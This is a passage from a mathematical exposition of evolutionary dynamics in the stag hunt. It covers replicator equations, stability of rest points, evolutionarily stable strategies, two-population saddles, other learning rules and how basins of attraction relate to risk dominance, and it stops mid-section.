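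Suppose again that 70 per cent hunt stag. A hare hunter who compares himself with a stag hunter may switch only if the stag hunter earned 5, which has probability 0.7. In that case he switches with probability 1/4 if he earned 4 himself, and with probability 3/4 if he earned 2, so he switches in 28 per cent of these comparisons. A stag hunter who compares himself with a hare hunter may switch only if he earned 0, which has probability 0.3. In that case he switches with certainty if the hare hunter earned 4, and with probability 1/2 if the hare hunter earned 2, so he switches in 25.5 per cent of these comparisons.

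The 2.5 per cent difference is the difference in expected payoffs (3.5 − 3.4) divided by 4, and the same relation holds for any x. Stag hunters compare themselves with hare hunters as often as hare hunters compare themselves with stag hunters, so the net flow towards stag is x(1 − x)(u_S − u_H)/4, which is the replicator equation at a quarter of the speed. The cancellation also works with more than two actions, as *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) shows.

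The result depends on hunters copying others with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Fontanari shows that a nonlinear rule gives a different equation. For example, hunters might always copy anyone who earned more, however small the difference. In the running game, a successful stag hunter earns more than any hare hunter and an unsuccessful one earns less, so under this rule stag would spread whenever more than half the population hunted it. At 60 per cent it would spread even though the average payoff is 3.0 for stag and 3.2 for hare.

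Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gives a reason to use the proportional rule instead. His players know almost nothing about their game, remember one round, and see the action and payoff of one other player. He looks for rules that never lower a player's expected payoff, whatever the game and whatever the others are doing. Always copying the player with the higher payoff fails this test, because that payoff may have been luck. Proportional imitation passes and gives the largest expected improvement of all the rules that pass. It is the only rule that achieves this improvement without ever copying a player with a lower payoff. Schlag's model has two kinds of player, such as buyers and sellers, and its link to the replicator equation is an approximation for large populations in the short run. *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* dates the proportional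 rule to 1992.

### The three rest points

Putting the payoffs into the replicator equation gives

$$x' = x(1-x)\big[(R-S-T+P)\,x-(P-S)\big] .$$

In the running game, the replicator equation is x′ = x(1 − x)(3x − 2). Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, uses a stag hunt in which a hare is always worth 3, with R = 5 and S = 0, and gets x′ = x(1 − x)(5x − 3). The last factor is zero at the stag threshold, which is 2/3 in the running game and 3/5 in Miękisz's.

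A rest point is a state at which x′ = 0, so the population stays there if nothing disturbs it. The running game has three, at x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1. All-hare and all-stag are rest points in every two-action game, even when they are not equilibria, because reproduction and copying cannot introduce an action that nobody uses. For example, all-cooperate is a rest point of the prisoner's dilemma, even though a single defector would spread.

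Stability therefore depends on what happens after a disturbance. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it, and unstable if even arbitrarily small disturbances can carry the population well away.

The usual test is to linearise the equation by replacing the curve near a rest point with a straight line of the same slope. If d is a small distance from the rest point, then d changes at a rate of roughly d times the slope, so it shrinks exponentially when the slope is negative and grows exponentially when the slope is positive. Multiplying out the running game's equation gives −3x³ + 5x² − 2x, whose slope at any x is −9x² + 10x − 2.

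| Rest point | Slope in general | Running game | Easy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hare (x = 0) | −(P − S) | −2 | −1 |
| Mixed (x = x*) | (R − T)(P − S)/(R − S − T + P) | +2/3 | +3/4 |
| All stag (x = 1) | −(R − T) | −1 | −3 |

At each pure equilibrium the slope is minus the loss from deviating alone, so the larger that loss, the faster a few deviants disappear. At the mixed equilibrium the slope is the product of the two losses divided by their sum. Both losses are positive in every stag hunt, so this slope is positive and the mixed equilibrium is unstable. In the running game a small deviation from 2/3 doubles in about one unit of time.

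At the mixed equilibrium, stag and hare have the same expected payoff. If the share of stag hunters rises by one percentage point, everyone is more likely to meet one, which raises the expected payoff from stag by 0.05 but the payoff from hare by only 0.02. Stag's expected payoff is now 0.03 higher, so more hunters switch to stag and the gap widens. If the share falls slightly instead, the payoff from stag drops faster than the payoff from hare, so more hunters switch to hare and the share falls further.

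Linearising describes the dynamics only near a rest point, but with two actions the sign of 3x − 2 gives the direction of change at every state between 0 and 1. When the share x of stag hunters is between 2/3 and 1, it rises, and because there is no rest point in between, it approaches 1. When x is between 0 and 2/3, it falls towards 0 for the same reason. The basin of attraction of all-stag, meaning the starting states that lead there, is therefore every x above 2/3, and that of all-hare is every x below 2/3. In the easy game the boundary is at 1/4.

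In a game with many strategies, the boundaries between basins can be complicated surfaces. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) notes that they often have no formula, so researchers estimate basin sizes by computer.

### Two populations that start seven points apart

The table shows the share of stag hunters in two populations, calculated from the replicator equation for the running game. One population starts with 70 per cent stag hunters, where stag has a slightly higher payoff than hare. The other starts with 63 per cent, where the payoff is 3.15 for stag and 3.26 for hare.

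| Time | Starting at 0.70 | Starting at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.982 | 0.003 |

Both populations move slowly at first, because the two actions have almost equal payoffs when the share playing stag is near 2/3. They speed up as the payoff difference grows, then slow down again when few players are left using the losing action. The second population reaches hare sooner than the first reaches stag, because a deviator loses 2 at hare and only 1 at stag.

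The average payoff in the second population, 3x² + 2, also falls, from 3.19 at the start to 2 at the end, even though the better-paid action spreads at every moment. Each hunter who switches to hare gets a higher payoff than he would with stag, but he lowers the payoff of everyone he might meet.

### Not an evolutionarily stable strategy

The idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, gives another way to show that the mixed equilibrium is unstable, without using any equation of motion. John Maynard Smith and George Price published the idea in 1973, and Maynard Smith credited it to Price, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

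A strategy is an ESS if, once everyone uses it, any small group that uses a different strategy earns less than the rest. Hofbauer and Sigmund divide this into two conditions. First, no rival strategy may earn more against the ESS than the ESS earns against itself, so an ESS must be a Nash equilibrium. Second, if the two earn the same against the ESS, the ESS must earn more against the rival than the rival earns against itself.

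The first condition is enough for pure stag and pure hare, because any other strategy earns strictly less against them. Stag hunters can still take over a population of hare hunters if they make up more than two thirds of it after they arrive, and hare hunters can take over a population of stag hunters if they make up more than one third. Hofbauer and Sigmund call such a threshold an invasion barrier.

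The first condition can't determine whether the mixed strategy x* is an ESS, because every strategy earns the same payoff against x*. By the second condition, x* is an ESS only if u(x*, y) is greater than u(y, y) for every other y, where u(p, y) is the expected payoff of a player who hunts stag with probability p against one who hunts stag with probability y. King (2019), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the corresponding test for games with any number of actions, and that test needs to hold only for strategies close to the one being tested.

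The proof takes three steps.

1. The two players being compared face the same opponent and differ only in how often they hunt stag. Their payoffs therefore differ by x* − y times the advantage of stag over hare, so u(x*, y) − u(y, y) = (x* − y)(u_S − u_H).
2. Against an opponent who hunts stag with probability y, the advantage of stag is (R − S − T + P)y − (P − S). This is zero at y = x*, so it equals (R − S − T + P)(y − x*).
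3. Multiplying the two gives

$$u(x^*,y)-u(y,y) = -(R-S-T+P)\,(y-x^*)^2 .$$

In a stag hunt, R − S − T + P is the sum of the two deviation losses, so it is positive. The right-hand side is therefore negative for every y other than x*, and the mixed strategy fails the ESS condition against every rival, including one that hunts stag only slightly more or less often.

In the running game, the mixed strategy earns 3(y − 2/3)² less against a player who hunts stag with probability y than that player's own strategy would. Against a player who always hunts stag, the mixed strategy earns 14/3 and always hunting stag earns 5. Against a player who always hunts hare, the mixed strategy earns 2/3 and always hunting hare earns 2.

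The ESS test and the replicator equation give the same answer here, and Taylor and Jonker note that with two actions they always do, apart from borderline cases. With three actions the answers can differ, and Taylor and Jonker give a game in which the population returns to a mixed equilibrium that is not an ESS. A small group of types 1 and 2 can earn more on average than the rest of the population, but type 2 earns much more than type 1, so the group's proportions change and the population spirals into the equilibrium. The population cannot spiral with only two actions, because the share of stag hunters can only rise or fall.

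### Hawk-dove and the general rule

Changing the sign of R − S − T + P reverses the result. The hawk-dove example from the first section has R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, so this sum is −2 and the mixed equilibrium is at 1/2. The identity becomes

$$u(x^*,y)-u(y,y) = 2\left(y-\tfrac12\right)^2 ,$$

which is positive for every other y. The mixed strategy is an ESS. The replicator equation is x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), with a slope of −1/2 at the mixture and +1 at each end. A population that starts with any mixture of the two actions moves to half and half.

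The feedback is in the opposite direction. If the share of cooperators rises by one percentage point, the payoff from cooperating rises by 0.01 and the payoff from not cooperating by 0.03. Each action does relatively better when it is rarer, so the population returns to the mixed equilibrium after a small deviation.

The signs of R − T and P − S therefore determine the pattern of the dynamics in any game with two actions. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* calls the possible patterns bistability, coexistence, dominance and neutrality.

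| R − T | P − S | Pattern | Where a mixed population goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Bistability | All stag above x*, all hare below it | Stag hunt |
| − | − | Coexistence | The mixture x* | Hawk-dove |
| − | + | Dominance | All hare | Prisoner's dilemma |
| + | − | Dominance | All stag | Harmony game |
| 0 | 0 | Neutrality | Nowhere | Both actions always pay the same |

The rule follows from the slopes at the ends, which are −(P − S) at all-hare and −(R − T) at all-stag. If both ends attract, a point between them must repel, and if both ends repel, a point between them must attract. If exactly one of the differences is zero, the slope at that end is zero and linearising does not determine its stability, but the sign of u_S − u_H does. For example, if R = T and P > S, hare has the higher payoff in every mixed population and takes over.

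In the neutral case every state is a rest point. Each is stable because a small disturbance leaves the population nearby, but none is asymptotically stable because the population does not return to its original state.

### Payoff dominance has no effect

The replicator equation depends on the payoffs only through u_S − u_H. Adding a constant c to both R and T raises the expected payoff of each action by cx, so the difference and the motion stay the same. Adding c to both S and P raises both expected payoffs by c(1 − x), which also leaves the motion unchanged. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general version for games with any number of actions, and King gives it as a lemma. In every case, the added payoff cancels because it depends on whom a player meets, and in a well-mixed population a player's own action does not affect whom he meets.

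The first two sections used this kind of subtraction to show that a player's incentives can stay the same while the ranking of the equilibria by payoff changes. The population dynamics also stay the same. Subtracting 4 from R and T in the running game gives R = 1, S = 0, T = 0 and P = 2. Two hare hunters now get 2 each and two stag hunters get 1 each, so hare-hare is payoff dominant. But R − S − T + P is still 3 and P − S is still 2, so the replicator equation is still x′ = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

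The table of the two populations therefore applies to this game unchanged. A population that starts at 0.70 still moves to all-stag, where everyone gets 1, even though everyone would get 2 at all-hare. In the original game, the same movement took the population to the better equilibrium. So if populations follow the replicator equation, the fact that an equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff does not explain why a population would reach it.

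The subtraction changes neither risk dominance nor the basins of attraction.

Payoff dominance still affects how fast a population grows. When payoffs are rates of reproduction, an all-stag population in the original game grows at rate 5 and an all-hare population at rate 2. After the subtraction, the rates are 1 and 2. The replicator equation leaves out these growth rates because it tracks only the shares of the two types within one population, and an advantage common to everyone doesn't change those shares.

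Multiplying all four payoffs by the same positive number changes only the speed of the motion. If the payoffs in the running game were ten times as large, the two populations would follow the same paths in a tenth of the time.

### Populations of pure types and populations of randomisers

A population can be at the mixed equilibrium either as a mixture of pure types or as identical hunters who each randomise, and instability means something different in each case. Taylor and Jonker mention both interpretations but do not distinguish between them in their mathematics. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith, in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, note that some theories treat the two kinds of population as equivalent although natural selection distinguishes between them.

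In a population of pure types, the unstable quantity is the share x of stag hunters. If chance shifts x slightly away from the mixed equilibrium, the two types no longer earn the same, and x moves further away, as the replicator equation describes. Imitation also naturally leads to a population of pure types if hunters can see what others did but not the probabilities behind it.

In a population of identical randomisers there are no proportions to change. Everyone has the same strategy and the same expected payoff, so selection has nothing to work on until someone arrives with a different strategy. Instability here means that such a newcomer can spread. Suppose a share z of the population consists of mutants who hunt stag with probability y, and the rest hunt stag with probability x*. Hofbauer and Sigmund's equation for an invader then reduces to

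$$z' = (R-S-T+P)\,(y-x^*)^2\,z^2(1-z) .$$

In a stag hunt this is positive for every y other than x*, so every kind of mutant spreads. The expression is the ESS identity again, with an extra factor of z. The factor appears because mutants earn as much as residents when they meet residents and more only when they meet each other, which hardly ever happens while mutants are rare.

A population of randomisers therefore leaves the equilibrium much more slowly than a population of pure types. Suppose that 1 per cent of the randomisers in the running game turn into hunters who always choose stag. The probability of meeting stag rises from 2/3 to 0.67. The mutants take about 308 units of time to reach half the population, when the overall share of stag is 5/6. A population of pure types that starts at 0.67 reaches 5/6 in about 6.4 units.

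Linearising cannot show that the randomisers are unstable, because the slope at z = 0 is zero and the growth comes entirely from the z² term.

Mutants spread even more slowly when their behaviour is close to that of the residents, because the growth rate depends on the square of the difference. A group that starts at 1 per cent of the population and always hunts hare takes about 77 units of time to reach half, while one that hunts stag with probability 0.6 takes about 7,700. But if the 0.6 group does take over, the population has left the equilibrium. The payoff is then 3.2 for hare and 3.0 for stag, and mutants who always hunt hare have an advantage of 0.12 over the residents, however rare they are.

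In hawk-dove the invader equation has the opposite sign, so a population of randomisers who cooperate with probability 1/2 drives out any mutant, though slowly when the mutant is rare. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem by Ross Cressman that also covers mixtures of pure types and randomisers. If a strategy is an ESS, then for any set of types that could produce it as their average, the population's average behaviour returns to it after starting close enough. The converse also holds, so the mixed strategy of a stag hunt lacks this property because it is not an ESS.

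## How far the instability extends: two populations and other learning rules

The proof so far covers one population whose members can all meet each other and whose behaviour follows the replicator equation. Many stag hunts have two separate sides, such as shops deciding whether to accept a new payment card and customers deciding whether to carry it. People also learn in ways the replicator equation does not describe. The mixed equilibrium of a stag hunt is still unstable with two populations and under most other learning rules. In hawk-dove, the mixed equilibrium is stable with one population but not with two.

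### Two villages

Suppose that hunters from a hill village always hunt with partners from a valley village and never with each other. Let x be the share of stag hunters in the hill village and y the share in the valley. In the running game, a hill hunter expects 5y from stag and 2 + 2y from hare, so the replicator equations are

$$x' = x(1-x)(3y-2) , \qquad y' = y(1-y)(3x-2) .$$

Stag hunting spreads in the hill village whenever more than two thirds of the valley hunters hunt stag, no matter how few hill hunters do. Both villages are at rest at (2/3, 2/3), the mixed equilibrium.

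To linearise two equations, we need four slopes, one for the effect of each share on each rate of change. The table of these slopes is the Jacobian matrix, and at (2/3, 2/3) it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Two entries are zero because a village's own share does not affect which action gives its members the higher payoff. The other two are 3 × 2/3 × 1/3.

A small deviation along an eigenvector of this matrix keeps its direction as it grows or shrinks, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. If both villages have too many stag hunters by the same small amount, the deviation grows at rate 2/3, because the excess in each village makes stag the better choice in the other. If the hill has too many and the valley too few by the same small amount, the deviation shrinks at rate 2/3. The shortage in the valley makes hare the better choice on the hill, and the excess on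 the hill makes stag the better choice in the valley, so both shares return towards 2/3. Because the equilibrium attracts in one direction and repels in another, it is a saddle and therefore unstable.

Most deviations combine the two directions. Suppose the hill starts 3 percentage points above 2/3 and the valley 1 point below. This is a joint excess of 1 point plus an opposite deviation of 2 points, up for the hill and down for the valley. The opposite part shrinks while the joint part grows, so the valley is back at 2/3 after about half a unit of time, and both shares rise from then on.

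In any stag hunt between two populations, the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are plus and minus (R − T)(P − S)/(R − S − T + P). The positive one equals the slope at the mixed equilibrium in a single population, because two populations that start with equal shares of stag hunters always have shares equal to each other, and so behave as one population would.

### Almost every starting state leads elsewhere

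Some starting states do lead to the mixed equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, study the running game between two populations and find a quantity that never changes as the shares move:

$$\frac{x^2(1-x)}{y^2(1-y)} .$$

It equals 1 at the mixed equilibrium, so it must equal 1 on any path that leads there. That leaves the diagonal x = y, along which the villages move away, and one curve along which they approach:

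$$y = \tfrac12\left(1-x+\sqrt{1+2x-3x^2}\right) .$$

This curve is the boundary between the basins of attraction of stag-stag and hare-hare, and Panageas and Piliouras use it to calculate the size of each basin. If 90 per cent of the hill hunters hunt stag, the boundary is at about 35.4 per cent in the valley. If the valley starts just above it, at 36 per cent, the hill's share falls to about 72 per cent while the valley's rises to 2/3, and then both rise towards all-stag. If the valley starts at 35 per cent, its share rises to about 61.5 per cent while the hill's falls to 2/3, and then both fall towards all-hare.

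A curve has no area, so a starting state picked at random from the square of possible states has zero probability of being on it. Such a set is said to have measure zero. Panageas and Piliouras prove that in every network coordination game, the starting states from which the replicator equation leads to unstable rest points have measure zero. In these games each player plays a two-player game with each neighbour, and both players in a pair get the same payoff. The running game qualifies once we subtract 4 from R and T, which does not affect the dynamics. The theorem also covers linear congestion games, in which players choose among resources whose payoff falls in proportion to the number of users.

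Their proof starts from a standard result about differential equations. The states that stay close to an unstable rest point forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have measure zero. Any path that converges to the rest point must eventually enter this surface, so tracing the surface back by one unit of time, two units and so on covers all the states that lead to the rest point. Each of these sets has measure zero, and so does their union, because there are only countably many of them.

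That argument deals with one rest point at a time, but some games have infinitely many. Suppose a central hunter plays the running game with two neighbours. Every state in which the centre hunts stag with probability 2/3 and the neighbours' probabilities add up to 4/3 is an equilibrium, so the mixed equilibria form a line. The set of states that lead to any one of these equilibria has zero volume, but all these sets together could have positive volume. Panageas and Piliouras rule this out by covering all the unstable rest points with a finite number of neighbourhoods. They also prove that every path settles at a single rest point rather than drifting along the line for ever.

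We can estimate how long a population stays near the mixed equilibrium from the eigenvalue, but not from the measure-zero result. A joint deviation of one in a million takes about 17 units of time to grow to one in ten.

### Hawk-dove in two populations

In the hawk-dove example, with R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, the equations for two populations are

$$x' = x(1-x)(1-2y) , \qquad y' = y(1-y)(1-2x) .$$

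At the mixed equilibrium (1/2, 1/2), both off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −1/2. Joint deviations now shrink at rate 1/2 and opposite deviations grow at the same rate, so this equilibrium is a saddle too. Unless the starting state is on the boundary, if the hill has slightly more cooperators than the valley, the difference widens until everyone on the hill cooperates and nobody in the valley does.

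A single population has only one share of players using each strategy, so it can only deviate jointly from the mixed equilibrium. Joint deviations grow in the stag hunt, so the equilibrium is unstable with one population or two. In hawk-dove they shrink, so the equilibrium is unstable only with two populations. Whether people playing hawk-dove settle on mixing should therefore depend on whether they can tell two roles apart, which experimenters have tested.

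### Why no mixture attracts two populations

The same result holds for every game between two populations, whatever the payoffs. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, gives a short proof, which here uses the log-odds of stag in each village, u = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)). In these terms the replicator equations for the running game become

$$u' = 3y-2 , \qquad v' = 3x-2 .$$

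The rate of change of u depends only on the valley's share, and so only on v, while the rate of change of v depends only on u.

A small set of starting states forms a patch on a plane with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. All the states in a row have the same v, so the change in u slides the row sideways rigidly. The change in v likewise slides each column up or down. This sliding can stretch the patch into a long sliver, but it cannot change its area. If the mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable, a small patch around it would shrink to a point and its area would fall to zero, so the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable.

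With more actions, the patch has a volume instead of an area, and the replicator equation preserves this volume too. Hofbauer credits this discovery to E. Akin. The argument does not apply to pure equilibria, because the log-odds are infinite there. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that a rest point of the two-population equations is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

Hofbauer connects this with Selten's theorem that games between two populations have no mixed ESS. In one population, the hawk-dove mixture resists mutants because mutants do badly against each other. With two populations, a mutant on the hill never meets another hill mutant, so this disadvantage disappears.

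Dynamics that preserve volume can still have mixed equilibria that are not saddles. In matching pennies, one player wins a coin if both show the same side and the other wins it if they differ. The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian at the mixed equilibrium have opposite signs, so the eigenvalues are imaginary and the populations circle the equilibrium without approaching it or escaping.

### Changing the rule of adjustment

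Volume preservation depends on the exact form of the equations. Maynard Smith used a version that divides each population's growth rates by its average payoff. Hofbauer notes that this version shrinks volume and makes the mixed equilibrium of a constant-sum game such as matching pennies attract every path that starts with both actions present in each population.

The stag hunt's saddle is more robust. Hofbauer considers all rules under which the action with the higher expected payoff has the higher growth rate. Apart from degenerate cases, the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium under these rules are a positive multiple of those under the replicator equation. The stag hunt's eigenvalues of +2/3 and −2/3 therefore keep their opposite signs, and its mixed equilibrium remains a saddle. The rule of always copying anyone who earned more is outside this class, but it also moves a single population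 away from its tipping point on both sides.

Other learning rules describe two individuals who play each other repeatedly. In gradient play, each player changes his probability of stag at a rate equal to the payoff he would gain per unit of extra probability. In the running game this gives x′ = 3y − 2 and y′ = 3x − 2 while both probabilities are between 0 and 1, with eigenvalues +3 and −3. Vincent Crawford's *Learning behavior and mixed-strategy Nash equilibria* (1985) showed that mixed equilibria are unstable under rules of this kind in all finite games.

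*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) gives a short argument that play does not return to an equilibrium in which every player uses all his actions. A player's expected payoff is linear in his own probabilities, so the direction in which he wants to move does not depend on their current values. This makes the diagonal of the Jacobian zero. The eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, so their real parts cannot all be negative. Play does not always move away from the equilibrium, however, since continuous gradient play in matching pennies circles it.

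Follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms keep a running total of what each action would have earned and favour the actions with the highest totals, with a penalty that discourages putting all the probability on one action. The replicator equation is an example, since u′ = 3y − 2 means that the log-odds of stag add up its past advantage over hare. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that only strict equilibria can be stable and attracting under these algorithms. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that mixed equilibria also cannot be stable and attracting when players have only partial information about their payoffs, however they adjust their step sizes over time.

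An even broader result covers a whole class of learning rules. Each isolated equilibrium has an index, normally +1 or −1, and the indices in a game add up to +1. The two pure equilibria of a stag hunt have index +1 each, so the mixed one has −1. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, explains a theorem by Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger that an isolated equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every "natural" process of adjustment. In a natural process, players never move their probabilities in a direction that lowers their own expected payoff, and play comes to rest only at Nash equilibria. The replicator equation narrowly fails this definition because it also comes to rest where one village is all stag and the other all hare.

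### Learners who form beliefs

Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove a theorem about games with strict strategic complementarities without specifying an adjustment rule. Roughly, in these games we can rank each player's actions from low to high so that the gain from choosing a higher action strictly increases when the other players choose higher ones. Every stag hunt qualifies. With stag as the higher action, switching from hare to stag gains S − P against a hare hunter, which is always negative, and R − T against a stag hunter, which is always positive. In the running game, these gains are −2 and +1.

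A mixed equilibrium is "properly mixed" if at least one player really does randomise. Echenique and Edlin prove that if at least two players do, the equilibrium is unstable, on two assumptions about how players learn:

- **Myopic best reply.** In each round, a player chooses the action that is best given what he now believes, without trying to influence what others do later.
- **Weakly monotone beliefs.** Suppose that for some rounds a player sees only actions at least as high as any he had thought possible. He must not then expect lower play than he did before.

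They illustrate the proof with the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate on O or B. Player 1 gets 1 if both choose O and 2 if both choose B, and player 2's payoffs are the reverse. Both get nothing if their choices differ. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses O with probability 1/3 and player 2 with probability 2/3.

1. Suppose each player thinks the other is very slightly more likely to choose O than the equilibrium probability.
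2. Neither player is indifferent any more, so both choose O with certainty. A tiny change in beliefs has produced a large change in behaviour.
3. Each sees the other choose O, the higher action. Weakly monotone beliefs mean that neither now expects O less than before.
4. Both choose O again, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. The beliefs never return to the equilibrium.

The general proof follows the same steps with any number of players and with infinitely many actions, such as the prices competing firms can charge.

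A single random round can move two players permanently away from the mixed equilibrium. Suppose two hunters in the running game use fictitious play, in which each treats the other's past frequency of stag as the probability that he will choose it next. Each has seen 20 stags in 30 rounds, so both are indifferent, and both hunt stag with probability 2/3 in the next round. If both choose stag (probability 4/9), each has now seen 21 stags in 31 rounds, or 67.7 per cent, and they hunt stag for ever. If both choose hare, they hunt hare for ever. If they choose differently, they swap actions in the following round, after which each has seen 21 stags in 32 rounds, or 65.6 per cent, and both hunt hare from then on.

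Echenique and Edlin show that fictitious play satisfies weak monotonicity, and that Bayesian updating does too if a player can rank the strategies his opponents might be using from lower to higher. They also conclude that, except for borderline payoffs, a mixed equilibrium in a game with two players and two actions is either the only equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or unstable. The mixed equilibrium of hawk-dove is unstable because reversing the ranking of one player's actions turns the game into one of strategic complementarities. The reversal only makes sense if the two players have different roles, so this result does not contradict the stable mixture in a single population.

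### Players who are never exactly indifferent

Crawford's result relies on players who are indifferent between their actions at the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that a mixed equilibrium does not need such players, because small private differences in payoffs can give almost everyone a strict preference while the population as a whole still produces roughly the equilibrium mixture. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, used this idea, called purification, to reformulate the question of whether players can learn to mix. According to Echenique and Edlin, Fudenberg and Kreps proved that some equilibria that are unstable in Crawford's analysis become stable after purification.

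Purification does not make the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium stable. Suppose each hunter in the running game gets a private bonus for hunting stag, equally likely to be any amount between −0.1 and 0.1. The mixed equilibrium moves slightly, to 67.9 per cent stag. If hunters expect one percentage point more than that, the share who prefer stag rises by 15 points. If they expect more than 70 per cent, everyone prefers stag.

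Echenique and Edlin prove that purified equilibria are unstable in finite games with strict strategic complementarities when the error in beliefs is large compared with the private differences. They suspect that this condition may come from their method of proof. Hofbauer and Hopkins do not need the condition in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (2004) for partnership games, in which both players always get the same payoff. In their model, each population moves gradually towards a best reply smoothed by small disturbances to payoffs. The mixed equilibrium of a partnership game is then unstable for every admissible form of disturbance, provided the disturbance is small enough. Stag hunts become partnership games after a subtraction like the one above, and Hofbauer and Hopkins name them as a prominent example.

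They also prove that, conversely, the only games with a mixed equilibrium that is stable under every such disturbance are zero-sum games, again after rescaling. Almost every game with two players and two actions is equivalent to either a partnership game or a zero-sum game, depending on whether R − S − T + P has the same sign for both players. If the signs match, as in the stag hunt and hawk-dove, the game is equivalent to a partnership game, and any mixed equilibrium is a saddle. If they differ, as in matching pennies, it is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

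### Learners outside the theorems

Crawford's model excludes players who remember how payoffs have been changing and extrapolate. Toonsi and Shamma prove that learning rules with this kind of memory can stabilise any isolated mixed equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. This includes the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, but there the rule must itself be internally unstable.

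A hunter who thinks hare is "due" after a long run of stag violates weak monotonicity, and one who tries to teach his partner violates myopia. Suppose the partner uses fictitious play and has seen 10 stags in 20 rounds, so he hunts hare. A patient hunter can hunt stag alone for 11 rounds, after which the partner has seen 21 stags in 31 rounds and joins in. The patient hunter loses 2 per round, or 22 in total, and then earns an extra 3 in every round, so he comes out ahead if they meet at least eight more times. Echenique and Edlin's assumption of myopia fits best when partners change every round, because nobody then benefits from what he has taught. Teaching changes which pure equilibrium the pair reaches, but it does not restore the mixed equilibrium.

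Even learners who satisfy both assumptions may not reach a pure equilibrium. Echenique and Edlin prove only that beliefs can leave the mixture permanently. Suppose each hunter expects the other to repeat his last action, which is a weakly monotone belief. If one hunts stag and the other hare, they swap actions every round. Each earns 0 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2, which is what they would earn if both always hunted hare.

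## When risk dominance and the larger basin of attraction come apart

Almost every population that plays a stag hunt ends up all stag or all hare, depending on its starting state. The risk-dominant equilibrium does not always have the larger basin of attraction, although Panageas and Piliouras define an equilibrium as risk dominant "if it has the largest basin of attraction". Risk dominance compares products of deviation losses, so it depends only on the payoff table, whereas a basin also depends on who meets whom and how people learn. Under replicator dynamics, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin in symmetric games with two players and two actions. It may not when the two sides have different stakes, when more than two hunters take part, or when there are more than two actions.

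### Where they agree

With one population and two actions, hare's basin of attraction is the range of stag shares below the threshold x*, which covers 2/3 of all possible shares in the running game. Hare has the larger basin exactly when x* is above 1/2, which is one of the tests for hare being risk dominant.

Many other learning rules give the same basins as the replicator equation. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) compares that equation with best-response dynamics, in which a small part of the population continually switches to whichever action is currently best. With two actions, the one with the higher payoff becomes more common under both rules, so the population moves in the same direction, though possibly at a different speed.

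Even here, the risk-dominant strategy may not have the larger basin if hunters follow rules that do not track expected payoffs. If hunters always copy anyone who earned more, the tipping point in the running game is 1/2, so the two basins are equal although hare is risk dominant. *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium* proposes another dynamic, under which the efficient strategy has a much larger basin than the risk-dominant one.

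### The same game between two villages

For the hill and valley villages, with shares x and y of stag hunters, the possible states fill a square instead of a line. The conserved quantity from the last section requires every path to the mixed equilibrium of the running game to satisfy

$$x^2(1-x) = y^2(1-y) .$$

Moving everything to one side and factoring gives

$$(x-y)\,(x+y-x^2-xy-y^2) = 0 .$$

The first factor gives the diagonal, and the second gives the boundary between the basins, an arc of an ellipse through the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

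Panageas and Piliouras find the area below the curve by integration, but there is a shortcut. Hare's basin consists of the triangle with those three corners, which has area 1/2, and the sliver between the triangle's long side and the ellipse. The whole ellipse has area 2π/(3√3), or about 1.209. Stretching the plane until the ellipse becomes a circle makes the triangle equilateral, so the three slivers around it have equal areas. Each is (1.209 − 0.5)/3 = 0.2364. Hare's basin is therefore 0.7364 of the square and stag's is 0.2636, as Panageas and Piliouras report. (They introduce the game by saying that each player hunts hare with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. That is the probability of stag, as their own proof assumes.)

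Hare's basin is larger here than the 2/3 it has in a single population with the same payoffs. If we pick the two villages' starting shares at random, an unusually high share in one village tends to come with a more ordinary share in the other, so fewer pairs are high enough overall to end at stag. Stag's basin likewise grows in the easy game, from 0.75 of the line to about 0.84 of the square. In both games the risk-dominant equilibrium still has the larger basin.

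### Villages with different stakes

Suppose now that the two villages have different payoffs. Let a₁ be what a hill hunter loses by leaving stag-stag alone and a₂ what he loses by leaving hare-hare alone, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same losses in the valley. The replicator equations are

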